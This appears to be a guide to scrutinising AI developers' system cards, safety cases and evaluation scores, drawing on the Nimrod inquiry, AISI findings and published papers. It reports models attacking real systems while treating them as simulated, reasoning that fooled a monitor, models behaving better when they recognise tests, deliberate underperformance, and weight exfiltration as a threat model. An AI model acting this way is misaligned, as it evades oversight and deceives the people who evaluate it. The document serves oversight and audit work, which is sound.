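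Even an honest developer would hesitate to volunteer such damaging information, so when a developer does disclose it, it is worth asking whether the law required it or outsiders already knew. AISI had made the AISI incident public more than two months before Anthropic published its account. Staying silent would have gained Anthropic little, so admitting the incident is weak evidence of general candor. Better evidence is how much Anthropic added to what was already public, and whether those additions hurt the company.

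A developer's first disclosure of a problem can also understate it without any bad intent. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own testing and described them as closer to operational failures, in which the model had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. Anthropic later withdrew that reading. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

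The July count was incomplete as well. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set containing a fourth incident. Its staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad. Having to share records with an outsider seems to have done more to make this count complete than the original wish to disclose the incidents.

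The other suspicion is that developers publicize a model's dangers to advertise its power. Constellation Research asked in an earlier headline whether Anthropic's July disclosure was a "real worry or marketing". It's a fair question, since a customer or investor may well conclude that a model able to break into companies must be good at programming too. OpenAI's decision to treat all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in cybersecurity can also be read as either a warning or advertising, although OpenAI's policy then calls for additional safeguards, which cost money.

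Admissions about what a model can do differ from admissions about how well its developer controls it. A developer can attract business by saying its model is a formidable hacker, but is less likely to do so by admitting that it misjudged the model's behavior in July. Anthropic also disclosed that one kind of monitor it had tested would have missed the company's own Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. That disclosure is awkward for a company with a reputation for safety. However, Anthropic cites these incidents in support of slowing frontier AI development, a policy it already favors, so it is not wholly disinterested.

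A reported improvement in the next model needs the same care. In AISI's replays, Claude Opus 5.5 produced no attacks to analyze, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model more often suspecting that it is in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the same comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the result. A developer could accurately report a falling rate of bad behavior without mentioning that the model may have recognized the test.

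### Questions to put to any card

- Which version of the model did the developer test, with which safeguards switched on, and is that what customers get?
- When did the developer finish the tests, release the model and publish the card, and what has it changed in the card since?
- Which tests in the previous card are missing from this one, and why?
- Which scores could an outsider reproduce using only the card and access to the model?
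- What result would have delayed or stopped the release, and did the developer write that down before testing?
- Does the card cover how often the model seemed to know that it was in a test?
- What is the most damaging finding in the card, and what did the developer lose by printing it?
- Who outside the company already knew about that finding?
- Does it concern the model's power, or the developer's control over it?
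- Which outside people or firms took part in the tests?

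## Judging a safety case

A system card mainly reports what a developer did and measured. In a safety case, the developer must also explain why those results mean the system is safe enough. Kelly (2011), in *Safety Cases*, gives "knowledge imbalance" as one reason for using safety cases, since developers know more about their products than regulators do. Written reasoning gives reviewers much more to question. But people can write a long, official-looking case for a system they barely understand, and in older industries they have done so with fatal results.

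### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write code on its servers for 180 days. One danger is that the agent copies its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside the company. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use "AI system weights won't leave the server" as an example of what a developer might have to show. A very small safety case, with invented numbers, could look like this:

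- Claim: the agent can't copy its weights out of the company within 180 days.
- Argument: the weights take up 1,000 GB, and a network device lets the agent's servers send out at most 2 GB a day, so copying would take 500 days.
- Evidence: the size of the file, the device's settings, and the log of a test in which staff tried to exceed the limit.
- Assumptions: the data has no other way out, the agent can't change the settings, and no employee helps it.
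- Known objection: the agent could compress the weights first.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for UK nuclear inspectors, describes the argument as the link between a claim and its evidence. The device's settings on their own don't show that the weights are safe for 180 days. The reader also needs the size of the weights file and the division that gives the 180-day figure.

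The objection shows that the claim is false. Engineers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which loses some accuracy but would shrink the file to 250 GB. Copying it would then take 125 days. The company could fix this by lowering the limit to 0.5 GB a day, which brings the time back to 500 days. All the evidence in the first version was genuine, so a reviewer who checked only the evidence would have passed it.

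### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot air duct, most likely after overflowing during in-flight refueling. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, was meant to find dangers like this one. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

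*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser.

*MASSC Issue 3*, a UK military manual on aircraft safety cases, lists some of the errors in the Nimrod safety case. According to the case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the part of the aircraft where the fire later started, but that part had neither detection nor suppression. The hot duct was described as being in use only when the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout a flight. Fuel leaks were rated "improbable", with a leak from a pipe coupling expected once in a million flying hours, but the fleet had about 30 such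 leaks a year in 1988 and one a fortnight by 2006. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have taken 30 million flying hours, which is more than 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. Anyone who had looked inside the aircraft, asked a crew member or read the maintenance records could have caught these errors.

According to the Review's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately did not tell its customer at the handover meetings how many there were. The ministry's team later rated that hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off on the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures,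 and apologized.

This was mostly token work, with some selective reporting. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. He did not describe them inventing tests. An AI developer could easily make the same assumption about a model that its staff have used for months without trouble.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the people who flew and repaired the aircraft had played no part in writing its safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. He added that witnesses had made similar criticisms several years earlier to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One of them, a former railway inspector, complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening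 in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good.

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation have seen related problems. In some safety cases, the writers assume early on that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive a fire, and later treat this as fact. The inspectors have also seen expert judgment that almost always favors the developer, and difficulties put off to an action plan with no firm dates. Lists like this don't show how common hollow cases are, because nobody counted the good ones. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when used properly.

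### How the idea reached AI

Clymer and colleagues describe how to write a safety case for an advanced AI system. The developer describes the whole system and where it will operate, lists the outcomes it must prevent, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into parts, estimates the risk from each, and considers how the parts could cause harm together.

They sort the possible arguments into four kinds, each with its own weak point:

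| Argument | What the developer says | What a reviewer should question |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Were the testers about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous uses? |
| Control | The restrictions would stop it | Can the model or its users get around them? |
| Trustworthiness | The model could do it but won't | Could it be behaving well only until it has a good opportunity? |
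| Deference | Trusted AI advisers judge the model safe | Why should anyone trust the advisers? |

The network limit is a control argument. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on arguments further down the list as models become more capable. That would make safety cases harder to review, because reviewers can test a network limit in an afternoon but have no comparable way to test a model's intentions.

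In their sketch later that year, Buhl and colleagues imagine a developer who allows for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to write a new case. A reviewer can ask whether that has happened without understanding the rest of the argument. Buhl and colleagues also admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

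In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), of the University of York, which has a long history of research on safety cases, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases are usually arguments for release, written after the developer has built the model. In aviation, they say, engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. They also criticize one published AI example that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument for how the evidence supports the claim. They argue that if AI developers depart this far from established practice, the success of safety cases in other fields is no reason to expect success in AI.

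The criticism is fair for much of this work, but not all of it. Buhl and colleagues mention that some industries start the case before they build the system. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking a case after release and to withdraw approval if it no longer holds. The comparison with engines also has limits, because engineers can predict an engine part's behavior from its design much better than anyone can predict a model's behavior from its training. AI developers therefore have to rely more on testing the finished product.

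A safety case that grows along with the system is harder to fake than one written in the week before launch, when the developer already knows which results it has to explain. To fake a year of development records, the developer would have to invent decisions, doubts and changes of plan that fit what its engineers remember. Feakins and colleagues sketch a case that grows in this way, covering the danger of a model that hides its real aims and the danger of one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each danger, they include measures taken during development, at release and afterwards. Their evidence comes from published research, so the sketch illustrates a structure and doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

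### Whether arguing for safety biases the authors

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases altogether in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He expects that researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is. He thinks the pressure to argue this would be worse because the company would probably release the model even if the researchers failed to make a good case.

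Greenblatt would prefer a risk report that presents the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. The report wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. He wants outside experts with no financial ties to the company to review it and comment on anything the company removes before publication.

One objection is that risk reports let developers off too lightly. A developer that never looked for danger can truthfully report that it has found little evidence of any, whereas a developer required to make a safety case fails if it can't show its model is safe. Greenblatt agrees that developers should carry the burden of proof, but he expects that demanding safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, with criticism alongside it.

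Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case already requires its authors to gather evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt is criticizing bad practice that safety engineers have complained about for years. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubted that calling the document a risk report would do much to make its authors write about extreme dangers.

Nimrod partly supports each side. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies, and he wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would stop assuming safety. However, under the rules, the purpose of the Nimrod case was already to identify and deal with catastrophic hazards. BAE Systems' reports contained a long list of unresolved hazards, which is much of what a risk report should contain. The independent adviser signed off without reading them,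 and a better title would not have fixed that.

Risk reports can also leave out risks. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's first risk report, found some risks conspicuously missing from the 104-page document. It suggested adding a "Risks Not Considered" section that gives a reason for each omission. An honest developer could write this section with almost no effort, and a reviewer could compare it with the risks that other developers cover.

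Changing who writes the document would probably help more than renaming it. Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a separate risk case, arguing that the system is dangerous, and that regulators read it alongside the developer's safety case. They compare this to putting the system on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. This is fair as history, but it isn't a strong reason against paying a second team to look for flaws. That team would need enough access and time to find them.

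### When a language model writes the case

Long before language models could write, Haddon-Cave reported that some military safety cases followed such a repetitive format that secretaries at consulting firms had prepared them. A language model can follow the format just as well and connect every claim to something that looks like evidence.

A model can also write the list of known objections. In the network example, it would very likely suggest compression if asked how the limit could fail. A listed objection is therefore no longer much evidence that anyone at the company thought about it. The company's response to the objection is better evidence, especially if the company had to change something.

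A reviewer shouldn't reject a safety case because AI drafted it, since careful developers will also use AI to save time. A more serious problem is that a model told to argue that a system is safe will usually do so, whatever the evidence. A reviewer can quickly check for this by giving a model the same evidence and asking for the best argument that the system is dangerous. If that argument is just as convincing, the original deserves little weight.

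Diagrams deserve the same caution. Authors often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of flow chart that connects claims to the evidence below them. The chart can expose a claim with no evidence under it. But software can produce large charts even faster than consultants can, and Haddon-Cave, who had seen charts several yards long, warned that people find false comfort in complexity.

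### One claim, hollow and substantial

Here are two versions of the claim about the agent's weights:

| Part | Hollow version | Substantial version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of the weights leaving the company is very low | The agent can't copy its weights out within 180 days |
| Argument | The company has strong, layered network security | Compressed weights take up 250 GB, and at 0.5 GB a day copying takes 500 days |
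| Evidence | Security policy; expert judgment | Device settings from March 9; log of a March 10 attempt to exceed the limit |
| Assumptions | Security measures work as intended | No other way out: staff searched on March 5 and closed two |
| What would overturn it | Nothing stated | More than 0.5 GB leaving in a day; a way to compress the weights to 90 GB or less |
| Effect on the system | None | Limit cut from 2 GB to 0.5 GB; launch delayed by a week |

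The hollow version may well be true, but a reviewer can't use it. The substantial version is much easier to check, but a forger could have made up every line in ten minutes, so its value depends on whether the details hold up when someone checks them.

### Following a claim to dated evidence

A reviewer can pick a few claims at random and trace each one to the original record. For the March 10 test, the original record is the log on the network device, not a copy in an appendix. Dates alone prove little, as the copied audit files at BF Borgers showed. A date is stronger evidence if someone outside the developer's control, such as the company that maintains the device, also recorded it.

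Sometimes a reviewer should trace a claim all the way to a physical object. A reviewer who had done this for the Nimrod safety case's claim about fire suppression would have found a compartment with no fire suppression system.

This test mainly shows effort and honesty. It can establish that staff did the work they described, but not that the work supports the claim. *MASSC Issue 3* warns about spreadsheets full of links to documents that may be irrelevant, with no argument to explain why they matter. The first version of the network case would also have passed, with genuine settings, a genuine log and a false conclusion. (If the trail leads to a test score, the reviewer has to check the score as well.)

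### Naming the results that would overturn the case

A useful condition for reconsidering a safety case could plausibly occur, would be noticed by somebody, and leaves time to act. A developer can easily write that it would reconsider if the model's weights turned up for sale online, but that commitment is almost worthless because the harm has happened by then.

The 90 GB figure in the table is better. It is the most data that could leave in 180 days at 0.5 GB a day, so whoever wrote the case must have understood which number the argument depends on. That is some evidence of competence, although a language model could do the calculation. The figure is stronger evidence if the developer gave it to an outsider before testing, as with a clinical trial's analysis plan.

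### Whether the analysis changed anything

*MASSC Issue 3*, drawing on an article by Kelly, warns about the "apologetic" safety case. The people writing such a case start after the design is finished, and they explain away the uncomfortable facts they find because a redesign would cost too much. So a reviewer should ask when work on the case began and what the company did differently because of it. Safety work that never changes a product may still be good, because some products are safe from the start.

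A delayed release is expensive and leaves evidence outside the safety team. Customers may have received a new date, and engineers will remember the extra work. A developer could still blame safety for a delay that had another cause, so the reviewer should ask for the finding that led to the delay and check that it came first. A change made because of a finding shows that the company took the analysis seriously, but it shows competence only if it fixed the problem. Cutting the limit to 0.5 GB a day would fix it, but adding a paragraph to the security policy would not.

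A single safety case that led to no changes in the product means little, but a long series of them is more suspicious. If careful analysis led to a change 40% of the time, which is only a guess, the chance of ten careful cases in a row leading to no changes would be about 1 in 165.

### Asking the authors unprepared questions

A conversation is probably the best test of competence. *MASSC Issue 3* recommends building an argument that will stand up to "cross examination", and provides open-ended questions to ask the people responsible for a case. One is which safety measures they consider weak, and why they accept them. At the Nimrod handover meetings, the independent adviser failed to ask any intelligent questions.

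Asking what would happen if an assumption changed works well because the authors can't read the answer from the document. For the network case, a reviewer might ask what would happen if the company kept the agent for two years. Someone who understands the argument will soon answer that the claim fails after 500 days unless the company lowers the limit again. The reviewer might also ask what would happen if the agent also ran in a second data center with its own 0.5 GB limit. Copying would then take 250 days, so the claim would still hold, but with a much smaller margin. A harder question is who could raise the limit by mistake, and how the company would find out.

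A few questions can be enough to tell whether someone understands a safety case. Suppose, using invented percentages, that people who understand the case answer 80% of such questions well and people who don't answer 20% well. Someone who understands it would get at least four out of five right about 74% of the time, and someone who doesn't would do so less than 1% of the time. A result that good would be about 110 times as likely from someone who understood the case. The calculation assumes that the questions cover different subjects, since five questions about compression would test much the same knowledge.

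The reviewer should choose whom to ask and include people who run the system every day. A Nimrod crew member could have corrected the error about the hot duct in one sentence. Holding the conversation live and without an AI assistant also helps, because otherwise the reviewer may be testing the assistant.

Some good engineers are poor speakers, so a reviewer should let them look up a figure or draw a diagram. An expert who answers every question well may still be hiding a bad result. BAE Systems' staff knew about the open hazards and chose not to mention them. A reviewer should therefore also ask directly what remains unresolved, and then ask for the full list.

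## Checking evaluation scores

Many arguments in a safety case rely on a test score, such as "the model completed 4% of our hacking tasks". Even if the score is genuine, the reviewer has to find out whether the testers seriously tried to get a higher one.

### Demonstrations and null results

If a developer says that its model can break into a certain kind of network, a skeptic can supply a network and watch the model try. The developer could cheat by giving the model the answers or by showing only the one success in a thousand attempts, but neither works if the skeptic picks the task and counts the attempts. If the developer says that its model can't break in, the skeptic can only watch it fail, and almost any model will fail a badly run test. A null result ("we looked and found nothing") is therefore much easier to fake than a demonstration, and the developer can do it without writing anything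 false.

Suppose harmless models always produce a null result, and a good test detects 95% of dangerous models. A null result is then 20 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one (100% against 5%). If a careless version of the test detects only 20% of dangerous models, the ratio is 1.25 (100% against 80%), so a null result is almost no evidence that the model is harmless. A system card could describe a null result from either version in the same words.

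The number of trials matters too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a set of 520 harmful requests, the size of a public benchmark called AdvBench. If a model might give harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 harmless answers favor the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, they favor the lower one by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur checked eight sets of tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A single harmful answer that others can reproduce is enough to show that the model can produce it, a possibility that no number of harmless answers can rule out.

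*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, reports Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. This is right if the test was well run, but it doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell whether it was.

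### How a weak test produces a reassuring score

Prompting is where evaluators can most easily save effort. A model often does better with worked examples and room to reason than with a question alone. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers test AI models, could record whether researchers described their prompting but not whether the prompting was good. Readers of system cards have the same difficulty judging the quality of prompting.

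Testers can also stop too soon. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. Real attackers can usually try again, and 20 attempts will include at least one success about 88% of the time.

A single attempt can also be too short. Testers limit how many tokens (word fragments) a model may read and write on a task. The UK government's AISI and the security company Irregular raised these limits on some of their private hacking tests. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length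 of the longest hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

Missing tools have a similar effect. AISI found that extra budget seems to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running its code. A model that can't run code can't check its work this way, however many tokens it has.

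Finally, the testers may have used an early version of the model. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report that the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks from start to finish. A report on only the earlier version could have been accurate in every detail and still understated what the later one could do. (Proving which version a developer tested is a separate problem.)

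A small budget is sometimes enough. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual limit, so a larger budget would have wasted money. The reviewer needs some way to tell whether a low score would stay low on a better test.

### Positive controls, best known results and stated budgets

AI developers can check their evaluations with a positive control, which is a test on a case where the correct result is already known. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus, for example, also tests a sample that certainly contains it. If that sample comes back negative, something is wrong with the test. Similarly, before testing a new model, a developer can run the evaluation on an older model whose score other people have already published, with the same prompts, tools and limits. If others got 60% and the developer gets 35%, its setup is failing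 to bring out much of the older model's ability, so a low score for the new model is little evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

A control can also expose a broken test. UK AISI describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. Any model would have failed it, even without underperforming on purpose, and someone who saw only the scores might have been reassured. A person who knew the intended solution could have found the error by trying that solution.

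AISI has also used known cases to check a detector, a program it built to search test transcripts for cheating. It ran the program on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how often it misses cheating. Because the program may miss some cases, AISI treats its counts as minimums. A developer that reports "we found no cheating" should be able to say how many known examples its own detector caught.

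A control is fairly easy to fabricate, but a reviewer can repeat it if the older model is still available. The control must be about as hard as the real test, because even a weak setup will find an easy case. A successful control doesn't prove that the testers got the most out of the new model, which may need different prompting from the old one.

Reviewers can check a score by comparing it with the best known result. If outsiders have got a higher score from the same model, the developer's score is too low, whatever the reason. Human experts' scores are also a useful comparison. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, although one of the expert scores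 came from a harder version of the test. Reviewers should also check how old the comparison scores are, because McCaslin and colleagues note that some companies have made their models look better by comparing them with competitors' outdated scores.

The developer should also state its testing budget, including limits on tokens, time and money, the number of attempts and the tools available. Reporting scores at several budgets is better still. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, which would be roughly 5 points in this example. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a minimum for the model's ability. A score that has leveled off is much more reassuring, at least for that way of running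 the test.

Like other exact test conditions, a false budget is easy to write down but risky to publish, because a reviewer can repeat the test.

### Choosing among real scores

A developer that runs many honest tests can mislead readers by choosing which result to publish. The best-documented example concerns general ability, where developers want high scores. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test several versions in private and withhold the scores they didn't like. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4.

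Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had submitted its own models, so they had an interest in the outcome. But they disclosed this, and their basic complaint depends on simple statistics. If 27 identical models take a test whose scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will average about 6 points above their true score, and the lowest about 6 points below it. A developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge could publish the lowest.

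Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. A developer could likewise publish a list of all its safety test runs, with a reason for each one it left out of the average. It could still leave runs off the list, but it would be lying, and the employees who ran the tests would know.

### Test questions in the training data

A model can also score well because it has seen the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test word for word, with their answers and, in one case, a typing error from the original. It did this for 96% of the problems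 in HumanEval, a programming test.

The researchers then counted as wrong every answer to a question that the model had reproduced. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. Two of the others lost less than 2 points. The adjustment is harsh because ERNIE might have solved some of those questions without having seen them, so its real ability probably lies between the two figures.

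The same researchers found signs of leaked tests in a finished model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task asked the model to harmonize a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, it gave the four vocal ranges that a hidden grading program checked, although the instructions didn't mention them. Kimi's success rate also fell from 84% on 89 programming tasks to 68% on slightly altered versions. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks were harder.

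Leaked answers would make a model look more dangerous on a test of biological knowledge, so a developer has no reason to want its model to have seen them. But a developer does benefit from inflated scores on tests where a high score means safety. It could train its model to refuse the exact requests in a public safety test, get a nearly perfect score, and sell a model that still answers the same requests when they are reworded. A developer could also benefit from leaks that inflated its rivals' scores if it argues that its model adds little to what rivals already offer, as Reflection AI does for Beam. There is no evidence that this happened with Beam.

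Developers sometimes say that they removed test questions from their training data, but their scores may still be too high even if they are being honest. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing the questions isn't enough, because paraphrases, partial solutions and discussions of them can remain.

### The checks in order

A reviewer should begin by asking for item-level results, which show the mark for each question and attempt, and full transcripts, which show everything the model wrote and did. Together they can reveal refusals that the developer counted as ignorance, attempts that ran out of tokens just before the end, and tools that didn't work. An honest developer can easily provide them, since the program that runs the tests normally saves both.

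The set of transcripts has to be complete, because a missing batch can hide an incident, as one did at Anthropic. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic then searched a much larger set. A simple search for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. A reviewer could do something similar on a smaller scale and read a random sample themselves. Where transcripts contain dangerous biology, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

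The next check is whether the reported score is arithmetically possible. Suppose a developer reports 73.4% correct on 50 equally weighted questions, with one attempt at each. Getting 36 right gives 72% and getting 37 right gives 74%, so 73.4% is impossible. This is the GRIM test applied to a test score. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as partial credit or ten attempts at each question (367 correct out of 500 is exactly 73.4%). But the description of the test would still be wrong, so the reviewer should look for other errors in it.

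Readers can also check a reported margin of error against the number of questions. A score of 74% on 50 questions has a 95% margin of about 12 points either way if the questions are a sample of those the testers could have asked. A developer that reports a margin of 2 points for that score has either made a mistake or measured something narrower, such as how much the score changes when the testers run the same questions again.

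A reviewer who only checks the arithmetic won't catch a developer that invented the item-level results and added them up correctly. To catch this, the reviewer needs to rerun a random sample, chosen only after the developer has handed over the complete list. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a hacking run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so 60 runs would cost roughly $600.

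The last check is to use questions the developer has never seen. Rerunning the old questions can't expose leaked answers, because a model that memorized them will repeat them. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the harmful requests in a public test of 100 and 60% of 100 new ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large with 100 requests in each set, but it easily could with 25. The new requests might also be harder to recognize as harmful, so the reviewer should try both sets on a few other models. If those models show no gap, the developer's model has probably learned the public test.

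If a test runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can record new questions and train its next model on them. Keeping questions secret also stops outsiders from judging whether they are any good. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who hide part of their process. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set of questions after its last use.

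### What a random rerun can catch

Suppose that 5% of a developer's records are false and that rerunning a false record always exposes it. Each randomly chosen record has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 60 in the reviewer's sample are genuine is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The reviewer will therefore catch at least one false record about 95% of the time, whether the developer has 2,000 records or 2 million.

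| Share of records that are false | Reruns needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Whether to look for alterations to 1% of the records depends on how much they could matter. If the questions are weighted equally, these alterations can move the overall score by at most 1 point, which matters only if the developer's safety policy sets a limit just above the reported score. But if the test looks for a rare catastrophe, altering a single record could hide the only case found.

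The calculation assumes that a model gives the same result every time, but most don't. Models usually generate words partly at random, and a small difference early in a long task can decide whether the model succeeds. AISI says its own samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

Reruns can miss false records because the model's results vary from run to run. Suppose each false record reports a failure where the model succeeded, on a task it succeeds at half the time. Rerunning one of these tasks will expose the false record only half the time, so the chance that 60 reruns catch at least one falls from 95% to 78%. The reviewer would need 119 reruns to get back to 95%.

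Some honest records will also fail to match when rerun. If 10% of honest records come out differently, a reviewer who reruns 60 of them should expect about six mismatches, so a single mismatch doesn't show that a record was faked.

The direction of the mismatches is more informative. Honest variation should turn about as many failures into successes as successes into failures, while a developer hiding a danger will have altered records in only one direction. Suppose it changed 5% of the records from success to failure, on tasks the model reliably completes, and 10% of the unaltered records would also differ on a rerun. The reviewer would then need about 280 reruns for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of wrongly suspecting an honest developer. At $10 a run, that is $2,800, which is still cheap. Comparing directions would also help expose a developer that published the lowest of many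 real scores, because the reruns would tend to score higher.

### When the model recognizes the test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

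A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for signs that the model had acted on the belief. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, an examination of the model's internal activity linked awareness of the test to a specific choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema mainly complains that the system card gives little idea of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

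A 2025 experiment suggests that models can behave much better when they think they are being tested. Researchers edited the reasoning that models wrote before acting, according to the summary in *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25*. Removing the models' remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehavior from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. These were older models, and the effect may be much larger or smaller in current ones.

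A careful, honest developer could spend millions on alignment tests, publish every transcript and pass every check above, and still get a misleadingly good result because the model recognized the tests and behaved differently. A rerun would give the same result because the model would recognize it too, and new questions may look just as much like a test. UK AISI, which has no model to sell, has the same difficulty. It found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research unprompted, but it can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

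Running more tests doesn't solve this. Kaur points out that the results aren't independent if a model follows a single policy whenever it thinks someone is testing it. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of recognizing every test in a set and behaving well throughout. A clean result on the whole set is then at most about 3.3 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, even if the set contains a million tests.

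A model's recognition that it is being tested is a much weaker reason to discount bad results. After studying the July 2026 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues recommended that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 had often given invalid reasons for believing it was in one.

The problem is most obvious for alignment tests, which measure what a model will do. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* contrasts these with capability tests, which measure what a model can do. But a model could also hold back on a capability test. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS of AISI's findings from late 2025, reports that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence at the time that they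 did so spontaneously. A positive control on an older model wouldn't reveal deliberate underperformance in a new one.

More realistic tests should help. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, and also studied whether the models could tell test scenarios from real use. A developer that relies on realistic tests should also study whether its models can tell them from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities tests that models can't distinguish from real settings.

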